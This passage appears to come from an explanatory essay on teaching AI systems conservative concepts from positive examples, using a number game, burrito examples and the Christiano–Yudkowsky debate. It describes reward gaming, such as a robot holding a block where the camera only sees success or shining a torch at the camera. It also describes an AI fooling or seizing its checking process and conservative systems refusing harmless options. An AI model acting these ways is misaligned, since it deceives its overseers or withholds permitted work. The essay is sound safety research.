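For a goal classifier, θ depends on how the user took the pictures. Suppose the lamp is lit in half of all states, whether or not the cup is on the shelf. "Cup on the shelf with the lamp lit" then accepts half as many states as "cup on the shelf", so each independent picture of a success with the lamp lit doubles the odds of the narrower rule. Ten such pictures multiply the odds by 1,024. But if the user took all ten in one evening and never touched the lamp, they provide about one independent observation of the lamp, and the odds should only double.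 A classifier that treated them as ten independent observations would confidently reject a cup on the shelf with the lamp off.

### Why classifier training ignores size

Cross-entropy loss does not depend on how likely the training inputs were to be sampled. A rule that labels all seven training numbers correctly therefore has the same loss whether it accepts four numbers or fifty, and only negative examples force the model to narrow the boundary.

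*Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) shows the effect with an invented language of four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared in 18 grammatical sentences with one word order, in six ungrammatical sentences with another, and in no sentences with the third. A generative model, which learns how often each kind of sentence occurs, classified the missing combination as ungrammatical. If the verb allowed the third word order, some of the 18 grammatical sentences would probably have used it.

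Logistic regression classified the same combination as grammatical. Of the 30 training sentences with that word order, 27 were grammatical, as were most of those with the verb. The model therefore learned positive weights for both the word order and the verb, and the training data contained no evidence against combining them.

Hsu and Griffiths then taught the language to 22 people. Some heard an adult who always spoke correctly and a child who always made mistakes, and they tended to reject the missing combination. The others guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and were told if they were right, as a classifier is in training, and they tended to accept it. Both groups got the same sentences with the same labels, so the difference came from how they thought the sentences were produced.

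### Penalising acceptance far from the examples

A designer can also make breadth costly without assuming that the examples are random draws. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, do this for classifiers that will meet kinds of object missing from their training data. They call the region far from all known examples open space. Open space risk is the fraction of everything the classifier accepts that lies there:

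R<sub>O</sub> = (accepted volume in open space) / (total accepted volume).

Measuring both volumes inside a large ball keeps them finite. Training minimises R<sub>O</sub> + λR<sub>E</sub>, where R<sub>E</sub> is the error on the training data and λ sets its weight.

In the number game, suppose open space is every number more than 5 away from all the positive examples, so it runs from 25 to 100. "All odd numbers" accepts 50 numbers, and 38 of them are in open space, a risk of 76%. The other three rules accept no numbers there, so their risk is zero. The penalty therefore counts against the broadest rule but doesn't favour the exact list over the primes, and a preference for simplicity can decide among the remaining three. The designer has to choose the distance at which open space begins.

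Scheirer and colleagues worked with support vector machines, which place a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. A classifier with a single straight boundary accepts everything on one side of it, however far away. If a dog classifier has seen only birds and frogs as negative examples, it may accept a raccoon that falls on the dogs' side. Their method adds a second, parallel boundary on the far side of the positive examples, and adjusts both to balance the risk of rejecting dogs against the risk of accepting other animals.

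The region between two parallel boundaries still extends infinitely along them. In the small cow and camel model, which weights the background three times as heavily as the animal, the input (31, −7) gets the same score as a cow on grass, (1, 3), so no second parallel boundary can separate them.

Open space risk also does not address the cow on sand, which lies close to the training pictures. In their 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult et al. warned that a classifier will not necessarily be uncertain about inputs of an unknown kind. They concluded that the methods of the time could not handle such inputs adequately, especially in deep networks.

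### The most specific rule that fits

The conservative boundary corresponds directly to the specific boundary in older work on concept learning, which searched explicit lists of rules. Riddle (1998) defines the specific boundary as the set of most specific rules that fit the training data, and the general boundary as the set of most general ones. In the number game, the exact list forms the specific boundary and "all odd numbers" forms the general one. Every rule that fits the data accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects the even numbers, but the rules differ on which of the other 46 odd numbers they accept.

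A system that acts only when all the rules that fit its examples agree is using the most specific of those rules. If a rule can simply list the examples, the system has memorised them. The designer can prevent this by limiting the length of the rules. For the examples 3, 5, 13 and 19, the most specific rule within a 12-bit limit is the primes from 3 to 19, which also accepts 7, 11 and 17. Within 9 bits, it is the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and within 5 bits, it is all odd numbers. A boundary can be both simple and narrow in this sense, but the examples don't determine where the limit should be. A neural network also has no list of rules to check, although one way to look for disagreement is to refit a classifier with each of the two possible labels for a new input.

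### Making a new member without knowing the boundary

A robot can make a burrito without knowing exactly which objects are burritos. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) prove that a method can sometimes produce members of a concept even when no method can identify the concept. In their setting, an adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known and possibly infinite list of candidates. It then reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order, and never gives a negative example. Gold and Angluin had already shown that for many such lists, no method can be sure of eventually naming the right language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any such list, some method eventually produces only new strings from the language.

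For example, suppose the language contains either all strings or only those of even length. A learner can't tell which from any finite number of even-length examples, but if it produces only even-length strings, it is right in both cases. In general, the method keeps narrowing its guess, so it may eventually produce strings from only a sparse subset of the language.

Later proofs measure how much breadth the learner must give up. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) shows that a generator can become reliably valid and still cover a positive fraction of the language. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) report that the guaranteed fraction is one half when the strings are ranked in a fixed order. The adversary can claim the other half first, even if the generator knows the language. If the generator must instead cover a fair share of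 every large region, some lists of candidates reduce the guarantee to zero. When the strings have positions in two or more dimensions, there may be no generator that does best for every language, so a designer has to decide which candidates matter most.

These results concern the long run. The learner makes mistakes at first, gets no feedback and can't tell when it has stopped making them. The proofs also assume that every member of the language eventually appears among the examples, an assumption that fails for a set of photographs that never shows the cup in the dark.

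### Whether a penalty on false positives is enough

A larger penalty for false positives does not affect the choice among the four rules in the number game. None of them accepts 4, 14 or 28, so each has a false-positive rate of zero, and the penalty adds nothing to the loss however large it is. Several comments below the Arbital article suggest that a conservative boundary is just what a classifier learns when it has a preference for simple rules and a large penalty for false positives, and one proposes multiplying the false-positive rate in the loss by 100. A reply on the page identifies the underlying problem as training data that can be ambiguous in ways the designers don't know about.

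The penalty helps if the learner keeps track of every rule that fits. When the penalty for a false positive is 100 times that for a false negative, the learner should accept a number only if the probability that it belongs to the concept exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. Under weak sampling, 51 has a probability of 96%, so the learner rejects it but still accepts 7. A network that has learned to rely only on the background or the lamp no longer keeps track of the other rules that fit, and longer training can raise its confidence above any threshold.

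### What counts as narrow

The number of things a rule accepts depends on the range it is applied to. If the game used numbers from 1 to 20, "all odd numbers" would accept only ten of them and have a probability of 93% under the size principle. With the same examples but numbers from 1 to 1,000, its probability would be about 0.0002%.

The problem is harder for physical objects. Jessica Taylor, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, considers describing burritos by the exact arrangement of their atoms and treating the examples as uniform draws from a simple set of arrangements. A warm, irregular object corresponds to vastly more arrangements than a cold, orderly one, so adding orderly objects to a concept barely increases its size. Measuring a concept by its number of arrangements would therefore do too little to exclude burritos that nobody would recognise as food. A related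 proposal in the comments on the post, to prefer burritos that take little information to describe, has the same problem because it would select small, cold, crystalline ones.

Arbital argues that the boundary should enclose the causes of the AI's observations. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical images, so even a very narrow set of images may admit both. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* recounts a real case described by the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. A robot had learned to recognise when a block was in a slot, and it then held the block where it only appeared to the camera to be in the slot. Giving the robot its joint positions apparently fixed this, because they differed between the false success and the real ones.

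### Searching inside the boundary

A narrow boundary leaves fewer wrong answers available to a system that maximises something else, but the system may still select for those that remain. Suppose the concept is the primes from 3 to 19, but the learner accepts every odd number in that range. A system that picks the accepted number with the most divisors will choose 15, one of only two mistakes among the nine accepted numbers.

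To test for this danger, Arbital suggests counting an option as exceptional if it is the only accepted one with some special property that the search targeted. The number 15 would count as exceptional, because no other accepted number has four divisors. Arbital adds that this definition might run into strange problems, since any plan is special at least in that the AI chose it.

Taylor samples at random from what is allowed and measures how far the result departs from ordinary burritos. Let b(x) be the probability of burrito x under a distribution learned from the examples, and f(x) its probability under the distribution the AI actually uses. The number of bits of unnaturalness is the largest value of log<sub>2</sub>(f(x)/b(x)) over all burritos. If that number is N, the expected harm under f is at most 2<sup>N</sup> times the expected harm under b.

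If a machine can print only one in eight of the burritos in b, and the AI samples from those, N is 3 bits. If one ordinary burrito in a billion is dangerous, at most eight in a billion of the printed ones are. If the machine can print only one in a million, N is about 20 bits and the limit rises to about one in a thousand. In the worst case, every printable burrito is dangerous, so the AI is certain to make a dangerous one. The limit also weakens as the AI makes more burritos, because ten burritos at 3 bits each form a sequence with 30 bits of unnaturalness. An AI that searched for the single best burrito would usually have a far higher N than one that sampled, because it would put all its probability on one arrangement.

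This guarantee depends on how good the examples are. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Armstrong (2017) imagines that a burst of cosmic rays has made all food slightly radioactive while the AI collects its sample. By the time the AI has to make a burrito, the radiation has faded, and ordinary burritos no longer match the sample. Some of the sample burritos contained scraps of tin foil, so the AI has learned that a little metal is possible. A burrito full of nanomachines that adjust its carbon atoms could then count as more natural than a normal one. Taylor objected that nanomachines would be very unnatural. Armstrong replied that they would be improbable but possible, whereas the missing radioactivity had ruled out normal burritos.

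Armstrong calls the story convoluted and unlikely, but something similar could happen with the cup and the lamp. If the classifier has learned to require a lit lamp and the bulb burns out, shining a torch at the camera might be the easiest way for the robot to get a high score.

### Intended meaning or a definition someone can check

Paul Christiano (2016), an AI safety researcher, separated two aims that the burrito problem combines. The first is for the AI to extend the concept "burrito" to new objects as its designers intended. The second is for it to identify burritos when a burrito is defined as whatever some process would identify as one given enough time, and people can actually run that process. Christiano was "hopeless" about the first aim. He argued that the second would make special work on conservative concepts largely unnecessary. If the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy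 to learn, an AI that earns reward from the process can learn it and use it to avoid mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could build a process that the AI could neither seize nor fool with a poison unknown to the process's makers. Christiano answered that this depends on how powerful the process has to be. If it checks only 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each one as the AI does and still use half as many overall. He thought the process probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the AI, but he considered making its judgments reliable the biggest open problem in his approach.

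Christiano also proposed making the object most likely to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like one. In the number game, this works without the size principle. Under weak sampling, 7, 11 and 17 each have a probability above 99.999%, compared with 99.2% for 9 and 96% for 51. A system that picked the most probable new member would choose a prime below 20, as long as it kept the narrow rules in its calculation. It would get the benefit of pessimism about disputed cases without a separate penalty.

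Yudkowsky replied that the maximum might still be strange. If the good examples were fresh burritos and the bad ones stale, the AI might make an extremely fresh one unless one of its rules allowed for a burrito being too fresh. It might also model how people recognise burritos and build an odd object that makes them absolutely certain they are looking at one. He accepted that considering enough rules might produce conservative behaviour, but thought it could be easier to build in conservatism directly.

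### What refusing costs, and what asking changes

A narrow rule costs most when the concept is broad. The table compares the two kinds of mistake in the number game.

| Rule the learner adopts | Members refused if the concept is all odd numbers | Wrong acceptances if the concept is primes from 3 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 0% | 86% |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 82% | 22% |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 86% | 0% |
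| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 92% | 0% |

If any member will do, a learner that refuses 86% of them loses nothing, because it can still offer 7. The loss is large when the best options are unlike the examples. Every new way of making burritos produces some that the old ways rarely would, so an AI with a strict limit on unnaturalness could reject harmless improvements. Taylor calls this paralysis and sees no clear solution. Christiano likewise expected conservative systems to be at a significant disadvantage compared with other systems.

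Asking a person avoids some of that loss but carries a small penalty. Suppose accepting a real member gains 1 point, accepting a non-member loses 100, refusing scores zero and asking loses 0.05. If the probability that 51 is a member is about 96%, accepting it loses 2.8 points on average, while asking first gains 0.91. The learner can also use the answers in later decisions. If one of the four rules is right, the learner can find it with two questions, by asking about 9 and then about 51 if the answer was yes or 7 if it was no.

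A learner that wrongly applies the size principle would not ask about 51. At a probability of 2%, asking would gain 0.02 points on average, less than the 0.05-point penalty for asking, so the learner rejects 51 without reporting that a much simpler rule would have accepted it. Arbital suggests asking whenever more than one fairly simple concept fits the data, even if one is much simpler than the others. Its example is a set of pictures in which every camouflaged tank appears on a sunny day and every empty forest on a cloudy one. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pixels" all fit, and the system should find out which one the user meant.

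The same approach can apply to individual steps of a plan. An AI could buy and cook the ingredients without asking, and consult the user only before using a nanomachine. This means fewer questions, but the user couldn't answer some of them, because they can't see, for example, whether a burrito contains ricin.
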